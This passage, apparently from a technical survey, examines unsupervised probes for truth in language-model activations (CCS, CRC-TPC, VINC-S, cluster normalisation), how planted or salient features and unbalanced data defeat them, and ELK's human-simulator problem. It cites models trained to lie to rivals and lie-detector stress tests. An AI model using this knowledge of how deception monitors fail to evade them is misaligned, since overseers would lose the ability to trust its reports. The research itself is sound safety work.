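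| Probe on contrast pairs | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob | All questions to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89% | 75% | not applicable |
| Difference of means | 85% | 72% | not applicable |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| CRC-TPC | 66% | 54% | 36% |

For hard questions, the gap is between AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, so closing 75% of it gives an AUROC of 0.79 and closing 54% gives about 0.71. The models' activations therefore contain much of the correct answer even when the output is wrong, and both unsupervised probes recover some of it.

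The last column shows that CCS and CRC-TPC did much worse when trained on all questions, including Bob's, even though Mallen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the sign. They conclude that the two methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". The advantage they do see is that both methods rarely switch to following the model's output in Bob's contexts.

Varied wording also hurt the unsupervised probes. On Mistral 7B, CRC-TPC recovered 59% of the gap with a single template and 6% with a mixture of templates. CCS fell from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every text ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", CRC-TPC recovered 64% and CCS 52%. Differences in wording can thus behave like the loud coordinate, and the paraphrase term addresses this problem.

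These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, contrast pairs require activations from the answer word, but fine-tuning trained the models only to produce that word, so these activations lie outside what the models learned to handle. Second, the correct answer in Alice's contexts is also the answer the model learned to give, so we cannot tell from the labels which of the two a probe follows.

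*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and shows how large its effect can be. A Gemma-2-9B model learned through rewards to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally contexts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival contexts, while one trained on both contexts had 1.000. The ally-trained probe also reached 1.000 in earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues similarly found that logistic regression tracked truth in the middle layers but sometimes followed the model's output in later ones.

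### What each term contributed

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky models, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. They tried many combinations of the other three weights, with and without the variance term. At the earliest informative layer, every combination that included variance worked well. They also averaged the results over all layers to see larger differences. The AUROCs with the standardised templates were as follows.

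| Method | Transfer AUROC, all layers |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference of means | 0.63 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

These averages include early layers that contain little information, so they are not comparable to the AUROC of 0.79 above. The settings that included variance and left out negation consistency did best. Negation consistency lowered the average, although including variance partly offset this. EleutherAI had expected variance to be useless because it is "unprincipled", but it did at least as well as the labelled term. They also found that paraphrase invariance might help slightly.

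The tie among the best settings suggests that adding labels or invariance made almost no difference once variance was included. The scale of the matrices may be one reason. In the running example, the largest entry of S̄ is 72.2 and the label term is only 4, so a weight of 1 on labels cannot change which direction ranks first. Unless EleutherAI rescaled the matrices first, the variance term may have outweighed the others.

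The success of variance without negation consistency is surprising, because this combination picks topic in the running example. With α = 1 and β = σ = 0, it picks truth only if γ is above 0.8. Fine-tuning on a single task may have made the answer to that task unusually salient in the quirky models. The scoring rule could also help, because subtracting the score of x- cancels topic and leaves any truth signal in the direction. A probe with a weight of 0.95 on topic and 0.3 on truth would have a nearly perfect AUROC after this subtraction and averaging over ten wordings.

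EleutherAI describe the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful", because no method generalised predictably better than the others. VINC, the version without labels, is nevertheless the default probe in the software that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. They offer VINC as an alternative to CCS that trains faster.

### Whether truth survives rewording

The paraphrase term assumes that a model represents a statement's truth the same way regardless of wording. Suppose instead that half the wordings give a truth signal of ±4 and the other half give none. The average signal is still ±2, but the entry of W for truth rises from 2 to 10, which is more than the 8.2 that truth contributes to S̄. The penalty would then push the probe away from the truth direction.

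Some experiments suggest this concern is real. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. In all ten models they tested, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training data. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the loss was not just a failure of old probes to transfer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a more extreme result in models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. A direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, even when only individual words changed.

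*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much greater stability. Its probes kept an AUROC of 0.926 on rephrased answers to new questions, and the variance between correct and incorrect answers was about 17 times the variance between phrasings. However, it only rephrased answers by adding openings such as "To be precise", and it measured both variances in a subspace that already separates correct from incorrect answers.

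Training a model to be consistent across paraphrases has not clearly helped either. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of whether strong models can learn from weaker supervisors, added a loss term that penalized different answers to rephrased inputs and found no improvement on several language datasets. EleutherAI take this as some evidence against the paraphrase term but think the idea is worth testing again on more capable models, whose judgements may depend less on wording.

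### Whether variance helps or misleads

CRC-TPC uses the matrix S − N. Schouten and Bloem did better by dropping S, which gives DRC, while EleutherAI did better by dropping N. The experiments differed in several ways, so these results may not be as contradictory as they look.

| | EleutherAI | Schouten and Bloem |
|---|---|---|
| Models | quirky models, each fine-tuned on one task | Llama-2-7b |
| Position | answer word | answer word and full stop |
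| Layers | earliest informative layer, or all layers averaged | layer 16 |
| Measure | AUROC on harder questions where the model errs | accuracy on the dataset used for training |

The token position probably matters most. The strongest evidence against variance as a guide to truth comes from the full stop, where CRC-TPC fell close to chance on three datasets and DRC did not. At the answer word, the only position EleutherAI used, the two methods were within two points of each other on eight of the nine datasets. Both studies therefore suggest that variance is a good guide to truth at the answer word, at least on datasets where truth is already salient.

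Averaging over layers could explain some of the harm from negation consistency. The average counts every layer equally, including late layers where a probe may follow Bob's answers and score below 0.5. A term could therefore lower the average by reducing scores in layers nobody would choose for a probe. Schouten and Bloem used a single middle layer, so their results don't show whether the same thing happens in Llama-2-7b.

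The difference in measures is a less likely explanation, because Mallen and colleagues found that for CCS and CRC-TPC, AUROC on familiar data predicts transfer AUROC well. A probe close to chance on its own dataset, as CRC-TPC was at the full stop, is unlikely to do well elsewhere. The two measures can still disagree, since a probe that is accurate on familiar data may not follow truth when the model errs, which is what the transfer test checks.

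The remaining conflict is therefore small. EleutherAI's best settings and CRC-TPC differed by 0.037 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and EleutherAI describes all its effects as small. Schouten and Bloem found differences of about 40 points in accuracy, but on only three datasets and at one position. They also don't reject variance entirely, because DRC still favours high-variance directions among those that are contrast-consistent. Testing DRC, CRC-TPC and variance alone on the quirky models, at both positions and layer by layer, would show whether any real disagreement remains.

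Other work has tried to reduce the influence of irrelevant variance while still using CRC-TPC. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels truth but keeps features like topic, and groups the pairs by these averages. It then rescales the activations to unit variance within each group before fitting a probe. According to Schouten and Bloem, this improved the accuracy of both CCS and CRC-TPC in various settings.

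Variance may also be more useful for narrowing the search than for choosing the final direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) kept only the 100 principal components with the most variance and tested deception probes in three new situations. Probes trained on these components with labels from the new situations reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the components contained most of the necessary information. Probes trained on the full activations from the original situation reached only 0.606 to 0.874.

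## When another feature is stronger than truth

Every unsupervised method described so far identifies truth by how it flips between a statement and its negation. Other features flip too, and if one is stronger than truth, a probe will usually find it instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not favor truth over any other yes-or-no property. They also planted irrelevant words and opinions in prompts and showed that probes often tracked these instead of truth. Later researchers have looked for remedies and repeated the tests on more realistic data, where the probes still often fail.

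### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. The first theorem states that some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with h = 1. The proof is to write the probe down:

p+ = h and p- = 1 − h.

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss min(p+, p-)² is also zero. CCS answers a question by averaging p+ and 1 − p-, which both equal h, so the answer is h.

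The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Take any probe, and any list of answers that you would like it to give. Some other probe gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. To construct it, leave both probabilities alone on each question where the first probe already gives the desired answer. On every other question, replace p+ with 1 − p+ and p- with 1 − p-. The consistency loss on such a question becomes

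((1 − p+) + (1 − p-) − 1)² = (1 − p+ − p-)²,

which is what it was before. The average of p+ and 1 − p- changes from some value a to 1 − a, so the answer flips. (The exception is an average of exactly 0.5, which stays where it is.)

For the confidence loss, Farquhar and colleagues use the symmetric version introduced earlier. The replacement only reorders p+, p-, 1 − p+ and 1 − p-, so the smallest of the four is unchanged. The original confidence loss doesn't have this symmetry. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the replacement gives 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the original loss from 0.04 to 0.01 but leaves the symmetric loss at 0.01.

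Any sufficiently flexible classifier can give arbitrary answers to questions outside its training set. With CCS, the answers are arbitrary on the training questions too, because nothing in the loss refers to what is true. The earlier result that a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a small sample describes a similar problem, but that one goes away with enough data, whereas the theorems hold for any number of questions.

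However, both proofs set the probabilities for each question separately. A real CCS probe computes σ(w'x + b) from an activation, so it can follow h only if the activations contain a suitable direction, and even then training may find a different one. The theorems therefore show that the loss does not single out truth, but not that CCS will find something else in practice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, but argue that what CCS finds then depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model, and that nobody has a good argument that these favour truth.

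### Why a shared word does not simply cancel

Suppose we add the word "Banana" to half the questions and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both members of a contrast pair. A probe that detects "Banana" gives the two texts the same probability, which CCS penalises, and the word cancels when we subtract x- from x+. The added word behaves like the topic coordinate in the running example, so it is not obvious how it could lead any of these methods to the wrong direction.

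It can do so if the model also represents how the word combines with the answer label. If we code the label as +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the word as +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", their product is +1 for two of the four combinations and −1 for the other two.

| Text ends with | Label | Word | Label × word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive", "Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "negative", "Banana" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
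| "positive", "Shed" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "negative", "Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product is an exclusive or, meaning that it depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. It changes sign within each pair, in a direction that depends on the word. Subtracting its value for the "negative" text from its value for the "positive" one gives +2 for every "Banana" question and −2 for every "Shed" question. Centring removes the label column, which is constant across all the x+ texts, but doesn't change the product, because its mean is zero when each word appears in half of the questions. A probe along the product is perfectly contrast-consistent and sorts the questions by word.

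A linear probe cannot compute the product from the label and the word alone. Suppose that a·label + b·word + c were positive in the first and last rows and negative in the two middle ones. The first and last scores sum to 2c, so c would have to be positive, but the middle two also sum to 2c, so c would have to be negative. The model itself must therefore represent the product, or something correlated with it, along a separate direction.

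Truth has the same form. A text is true when its label matches the right answer, so truth is the product of the label and the right answer y. The truth coordinate in the running example is therefore 2y in x+ and −2y in x-. Removing every exclusive or from the activations can't protect a probe, because it would also remove truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* cites evidence that language models represent exclusive ors even of unrelated features. In one experiment, statements given to LLaMA-2-13B began with either "Alice" or "Bob", and half of them contained "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for this information. After the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, the probe could no longer beat 75%, the accuracy of detecting only whether at least one of the two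 was present. This suggests that the feature comes from training and not just from the model having thousands of dimensions. The exclusive or was also less prominent than the name and the negation, which were visible among the first three principal components, while it appeared only from about the sixth.

These combinations may arise even if the model has no dedicated mechanism for computing them. Suppose that changing the label from "negative" to "positive" moves the activation by u + v when "Banana" follows and by u − v when "Shed" follows. Centring removes the average movement u and leaves +v for "Banana" and −v for "Shed", which is a rival coordinate. The same would happen whenever the label's effect depends systematically on some property of the question, and it would be surprising if a large network had no such dependence.

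In the deception game studied by Jayabahu, the secret bit is the exclusive or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role. The probe trained on both roles scored perfectly, so the activations also represented the bit in some other way. The model may simply have kept a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes find planted features in practice. Their main model was Chinchilla-70B, and they used activations from layer 30 of 80. They compared CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means clustering, which divides the pair differences into two groups around two centres. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept the CCS run with the lowest loss.

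The first experiment used IMDb film reviews, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt, after the sentiment label. CRC-TPC, k-means and CCS all classified sentiment well without the added word, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with it. CRC-TPC, k-means and many runs of CCS instead separated the prompts by the added word, with 100% accuracy. The other CCS runs did not find sentiment either.

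The effect varied between datasets and models. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, the right answer remained the strongest feature and the planted word came second. CRC-TPC and k-means still did well there, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the planted word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected than Chinchilla. These differences fit the view that the methods find whichever contrastive feature is strongest, since a planted feature isn't always stronger than truth.

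The second experiment used a distraction more likely to occur in real prompts than a final "Banana". The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened in every layer of Chinchilla tested. The effect required more emphasis in T5-FLAN-XXL, so its prompts repeated the opinion several times.

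The probes may have found what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a simpler explanation fits equally well. The word "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and once as the label, and the probe may only detect whether the two words are the same, which is again the exclusive or of two words. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can miss the sentiment, but it is weak evidence that the probe found a simulated character's belief.

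The third experiment's prompts contain worked examples in which Alice names the topic of a text, but they never state her opinion on the question being tested. In the modified version, Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying the word. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. Comparing two copies of a word can't explain this result, but the prompt asks what Alice says, so these runs may have found whether the label was the one the model expected next.

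CRC-TPC and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer, although plots of the activations showed four clusters, which a probe could have divided by topic choice or by Alice's opinion. The experiment has also been hard to replicate. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports high accuracy on three other models without special treatment, and a weaker effect of Alice's stated opinion. The general problem is well established, but its size depends on the model.

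### Changing only the instructions

The fourth experiment planted no competing feature. It compared three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The plain prompt just asked whether an answer was true. Another told the model to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not be sensitive to such details.

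A later version of the test provides some evidence against the objection that the instructions helped the model work out the answers. It used Mistral-7B and CommonClaim, another dataset with many misleading statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives the following accuracies.

| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
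| CRC-TPC | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the activations contained about the same amount of linearly readable information about the answers in each case. The prompt seems to have changed how prominent that information was. Prompts can therefore strengthen the truth feature as well as competing features, but someone without labels would still not know which prompt had strengthened truth.

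Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and CRC-TPC agree more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. They take this as a sign that the consistency loss contributes little. The agreement is only modest evidence for that, since two quite different methods would also agree more than chance if the same questions were difficult for both.

### The rival in the running example

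The rival coordinate represents a planted feature in the running example. Its signal is ±3, compared with ±2 for truth, and both have the same noise. The table gives each coordinate's score on four objectives, including the CCS loss for a probe with a weight of 1 on that coordinate alone.

| Objective | truth | rival | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC (S − N) | 18 | 38 | higher |
| DRC (−N) | 8 | 18 | higher |
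| RRC with 1 added to each diagonal entry of S | 0.73 | 0.86 | higher |
| CCS loss | 0.07 | 0.02 | lower |

Rival ranks above truth on every objective. It wins the last three and comes second to loud on the first. Regularisation fixed the problem with quiet, but it does not help here. If a coordinate has an opposite signal of variance r and noise of variance 1, its pair correlation after adding ε to S is −2r/(2r + 2 + ε). For every ε, this is closer to −1 when r is larger, so the stronger of two equally noisy signals always ranks higher.

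The same formula explains why unsupervised probes often succeed. If the rival's signal were ±1, truth would score better on all four objectives. The methods can find truth when it is the strongest contrastive feature, which may have been the case in most of Burns and colleagues' datasets. In COPA, by contrast, a direction that seems to track sentiment was stronger than the one for the right answer, though no one had planted it.

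### Normalising each cluster separately

Some features that compete with truth can be removed without labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* does this using the fact that a planted word produces two features. The word's own coordinate is the same in both texts of a pair, while its product with the label flips between them.

The method groups pairs by the average of their two activations. Truth and the product of label and word both cancel in this average, but the word remains, so a clustering algorithm should ideally find a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. Within the "Banana" cluster, the product is +1 in every x+ and −1 in every x-, so centring x+ and x- separately removes this constant offset. Truth remains if "positive" is the right label for about half of the pairs in the cluster.

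These are the mean accuracies on IMDb reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Planted feature | Probe | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| random words | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Three of the four results improve by more than 20 points, though all remain below the labelled probe. The researchers used the clusters only in training and went back to ordinary centring on the test set, so the improvement comes from a better direction rather than special treatment of the test questions. Cluster normalisation changed no accuracy by more than one point with the three CommonClaim prompts, which makes sense because those prompts contain no distracting feature that varies between questions.

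The method requires averages that reveal the distracting feature clearly enough to form clusters but do not reveal the right answer. The second condition could fail for film reviews. A review's sentiment is the same in both texts, so averaging does not cancel it. If the algorithm clustered the reviews by sentiment, truth would be constant within each cluster and centring would remove it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* acknowledges the general assumption and says that it seems to hold in practice.

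Some rival features cancel out of the averages. In COPA, one answer may be pleasant and the other unpleasant. The order of the two flips sign between the two texts, just as truth does, so averaging cancels both. The rival in the running example also cancels. Its average is pure noise, so it forms no clusters and the method would not remove it.

### More realistic rivals

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data with less artificial distractions. Besides CCS and CRC-TPC, they tried prompting methods, probes trained on an easy labelled task, and ensembles of many probes. Most of these tests used Llama 3.1 8B.

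One test used problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt gave one correct and one incorrect solution and asked whether the first was more correct. The researchers then added one of three distractions to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Distraction | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | a drop of more than 10 points for most methods |
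| The solution has extra punctuation | within 5 points for most methods |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | within 2 points for most methods |

They suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the drop in accuracy and don't measure the variance of each feature. Unlike the other distractions, a professor's opinion is also normally evidence about the answer. A model that cannot solve the problem without writing out its reasoning might reasonably give weight to that opinion, even though the experimenters made it random.

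Cluster normalisation did not noticeably improve CCS or CRC-TPC when the professor was present, possibly because the professor's agreement with a solution is harder to detect in the averaged activations than a word like "Banana". The prompt gives only the professor's numerical answer, so the model has to match it with one of the two solutions. The averages may cluster by the subject of the problem instead, or not at all.

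In other tests, the competing feature was already present in the data. The LIAR dataset contains statements by politicians and others, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly gave the right answers. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched the political labels better than the factual ones, so asking for a feature was not enough to make it the strongest.

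An 8-billion-parameter model may not know many political facts, so some of the failure on LIAR could be due to ignorance rather than distraction by another feature. Ignorance is a less likely explanation in a test on comments from a news site, because judging whether a comment is sexually explicit requires little knowledge. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method but one still matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness. The exception was a prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. The ensembles that had avoided the competing feature on LIAR did not avoid the one here, so neither approach is a reliable fix.

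Probes trained with labels have a similar problem when the labels also match a feature other than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated probes from earlier work on models playing a character who denies facts. Most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but many did much worse on a variant in which true answers tended to be unlikely and to go against the instructions. In a separate test of whether the probes tracked compliance with instructions, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. Probes trained on data that separates truth from likelihood and compliance did much better.

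### Unbalanced training sets

Truth can also lose to a rival because, as noted earlier, centring weakens it when the answers are unbalanced. Let p be the proportion of training questions for which "Yes" is the right answer. The variable y is then +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 2p − 1. Since y² is always 1, the variance of y is

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p).

Centring multiplies the variance of the truth signal by this factor, which is 1 for a balanced dataset, 0.36 in the earlier example with 90% "Yes" answers, and 0.04 with 99%.

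In the running example, truth's score on DRC is 8 times this factor. If rival is left out, truth falls below loud, which scores 2, once p exceeds about 0.93. A balanced feature can overtake truth at an even lower p. For example, a rival whose signal has variance 2, half that of truth, scores 4 on DRC and overtakes truth once p exceeds about 0.85. An imbalance can therefore give the top score to a feature that would have ranked below truth in a balanced dataset.

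Unbalanced data are normal in some intended applications, such as looking for rare malicious actions among mostly harmless ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. At 99% and 100%, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the probe trained on an easy labelled task, which reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the smaller 8B model. The imbalance cannot affect that probe because it never uses the unbalanced data.

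Performance on these data was already low when the classes were balanced, with half of the sequences safe. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features unrelated to safety, such as length.

On GSM8K, CCS and CRC-TPC did much worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct, as the formula predicts. But when every solution was incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data or better, even though the formula gives zero in both cases. Canavan and colleagues describe this result as surprising.

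The asymmetry might arise because the model misjudges some solutions. The factor 4p(1 − p) applies to what the activations encode, which can differ from the labels. Suppose the model accepts 95% of correct solutions and 25% of incorrect ones. In a training set of correct solutions, the factor is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. In a set of incorrect solutions, it is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75, so most of the signal remains. These percentages are invented, and nobody has tested the explanation. One test would be to train a labelled probe on balanced data and check whether its scores vary more among incorrect solutions than among correct ones.

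If this is right, a dataset should be balanced by what the model represents as true, which is even harder to do without labels. Canavan and colleagues suggest using the model's ordinary answers as rough labels and resampling the data until those labels are balanced. They caution that the rough labels could track a feature other than truth.

### Questions without an answer

Using contrast pairs assumes that exactly one of the two texts is true. This assumption fails for questions of value, and a model may not represent either answer as true when a question is too hard for it. A good method would give both kinds of question scores in the middle of the range.

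To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They used Llama 3.1 70B and measured relative confidence, the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from variation among the mathematics questions:

½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores).

The mixture gives the two kinds of question equal weight. The relative confidence is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if the political scores all lie close to the average mathematics score. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every method that was unsupervised or trained only on an easy task had a relative confidence below 60%, which means that its scores showed about as much confidence on political opinions as on arithmetic.

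The methods failed for different reasons. Canavan and colleagues found that some unsupervised methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics, while the prompting method that relabels its own examples came to classify every politically liberal answer as correct. The first failure is another exclusive or. Whether a question is about mathematics is the same in both texts of a pair, just like a planted word, so this feature can split the pairs only through its product with the answer label. An 80-20 mixture would not remove this product either, but would weaken it and truth by the same factor, 4p(1 − p), which is 0.64 here.

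CCS's confidence loss also contributes to overconfidence, because it rewards probabilities far from 0.5 on every pair, including those where 0.5 would be right. Canavan and colleagues got good results from a labelled probe by setting its target to 0.5 for the political claims, but this requires knowing in advance which questions have no answer.

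## Consequences for eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) matters most in cases where people would be fooled, so it is most important to distinguish truth from what people believe. The two agree on nearly every question that anyone can check.

### Two reporters with the same loss

In Christiano and colleagues' security-camera example, an AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A predictor generates the video that each sequence of actions would produce, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. They then add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

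To work out what the reporter might learn, they suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has one variable for where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the person's variables from the predictor's, so it reports a theft even if the video still shows a diamond. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

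Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough in the worst case, and that something else must favour the direct translator. Suppose that a trusted person deliberately tampers with the camera, using one of a hundred weaknesses in its software, and labels the result. An observer who thinks of only a few other weaknesses sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets some training questions wrong. A reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, gets them right but still misses an attack based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor might still know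 things that people could not learn with reasonable resources.

A linear probe has an advantage over the reporters in this scenario because a weighted sum of activations cannot simulate a person's reasoning. The probe can find human belief only if the model has already computed it, but language models probably do compute it because they learn to predict human text. Burns has guessed that the truth-like features in current models correspond roughly to what a human would say is true. The probe's simplicity is also a limitation, since translating a model's variables into human concepts may take more than a weighted sum, in which case there is no truth direction to find.

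### Truth and human belief in the same matrices

A person who accepts a statement normally rejects its negation, so a feature for that person's belief flips within each contrast pair, just as truth does. In the running example, y is the right answer, which the model knows, and b is +1 if a person would answer "Yes" and −1 if they would answer "No". The belief coordinate has the same signal (±3) and noise as the earlier rival, so its pair correlation, like truth's, is close to −1.

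If the two signals were equally strong and equally noisy, swapping the coordinates would leave S and N unchanged, and no method that uses only those matrices could distinguish truth from the other signal. Similarly, the two reporters have identical loss. When the signals differ, their variance and noise determine which one comes first.

Unlike the earlier rival, human belief is correlated with truth. Suppose that people are right about 95% of the questions, with errors equally common in both directions. The correlation between y and b is then 0.9, and the covariance matrix of the two signals is

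C = [4, 5.4; 5.4, 9].

In this plane N = −2C and S = 2C + 2I, so CRC-TPC, DRC and RRC all have the same two eigenvectors. One blends truth and belief, with weights of about 0.54 and 0.84. The other has weights of 0.84 and −0.54 and mainly measures disagreement between them. The table gives the accuracy of a probe that compares the scores of x+ and x-.

| Direction | −N along it | Accuracy where people are right | Accuracy where people are wrong |
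|---|---|---|---|
| blend | 24.9 | 100% | 2% |
| disagreement | 1.1 | 54% | 100% |
| truth coordinate | 8 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The blend answers 95% of all questions correctly, which would look like a success on most benchmarks, but it repeats nearly every human error. The truth coordinate is not an eigenvector. If the signal strengths were exchanged, so that truth had the stronger signal, the blend would match the truth in 98% of the cases where truth and human belief differ. These methods can therefore work even when the model also represents human belief, but only if it happens to represent truth more strongly.

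### Which rivals further rules would remove

Truth obeys more rules than the one about negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that combining these rules would not single it out. In their tests, both CCS and a supervised probe failed to generalise in basic ways. The supervised probe failed on negated statements, and CCS sometimes found features uncorrelated with truth. Farquhar and colleagues summarise their conceptual argument as the claim that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth.

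The laws of logic rule out only assignments of "true" and "false" that contradict themselves. For example, ten independent claims can be labeled "true" or "false" in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. Each assignment determines the truth value of every statement built from the claims with "not", "and" and "or", and the result obeys every law of logic. One of these assignments is correct, another might be what a mistaken but logical person believes, and another might describe the world of a novel.

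The table shows which rules would exclude three of the rivals, assuming that the model represents each rival in the simplest way.

| Rule | Appended word | Pleasantness of an answer | A person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a negation has the opposite value | holds | holds if one answer is pleasant and the other is not | holds |
| a paraphrase has the same value | fails if each wording gets its own random word | holds | holds |
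| "A and B" is true only if both are | fails | probably fails | holds if the person reasons correctly |

Consistency rules for paraphrases and conjunctions are therefore worth adding, but they cannot distinguish truth from the beliefs of a consistent person. In an eigenvalue method, each rule would become a penalty like the paraphrase term in VINC-S. The directions for truth and for that person's beliefs would both have a penalty near zero, so their ranking would not change. A rule can separate the two only where the person reasons badly, and someone can be wrong because they don't know a fact, even if they reason well.

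Farquhar and colleagues similarly speculate that future methods with more rules could avoid distractions such as "Banana" but would still be liable to find the beliefs of simulated people.

None of this implies that models lack a truth feature. In a summary of their work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann say that tracking the truth often helps a system achieve other goals. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

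### Listing the candidates

In December 2022, Burns proposed a way around the problem that CCS might find what a human would say instead of what the model believes. The proposal assumes that a model represents only a few truth-like features on every input. These might include whether a statement is true, whether a human would think so, and perhaps what a misaligned AI would say. It would rarely be useful to represent what Bill Gates in particular would think. A researcher could search for one truth-like feature, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on until the list was complete. Burns imagined that choosing from the list would take one to three bits of information, enough to pick one of two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would not change the argument much.

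An eigenvalue decomposition produces a list like this in one computation. In the example above, however, the list contains the blend and the disagreement direction, not truth itself. DRC also ranks disagreement (1.1) below the loud coordinate (2).

Searching for uncorrelated features runs into the same difficulty. Truth has a correlation of 0.9 with human belief, so once the search has found belief, it can't also return truth. The part of truth that is uncorrelated with belief is y − 0.9b, which is only ±0.1 where people are right and ±1.9 where they are wrong. A researcher would therefore have to consider combinations of the candidate features as well as the features themselves. This is manageable with only two features, because any direction within about 34 degrees of the truth coordinate gets most questions right, both where people are right and where they are wrong, but it would be much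 harder with many overlapping beliefs.

Burns suggested choosing between truth and human belief by using questions that are too hard for people. On these questions, a feature for human belief should give an uncertain output, while a feature for the model's own belief should give a confident one. This fits the eigenvalue methods well because, if S and N come only from questions on which people have no opinion, the belief coordinate contains only noise and N is 0 along it, compared with −8 along truth.

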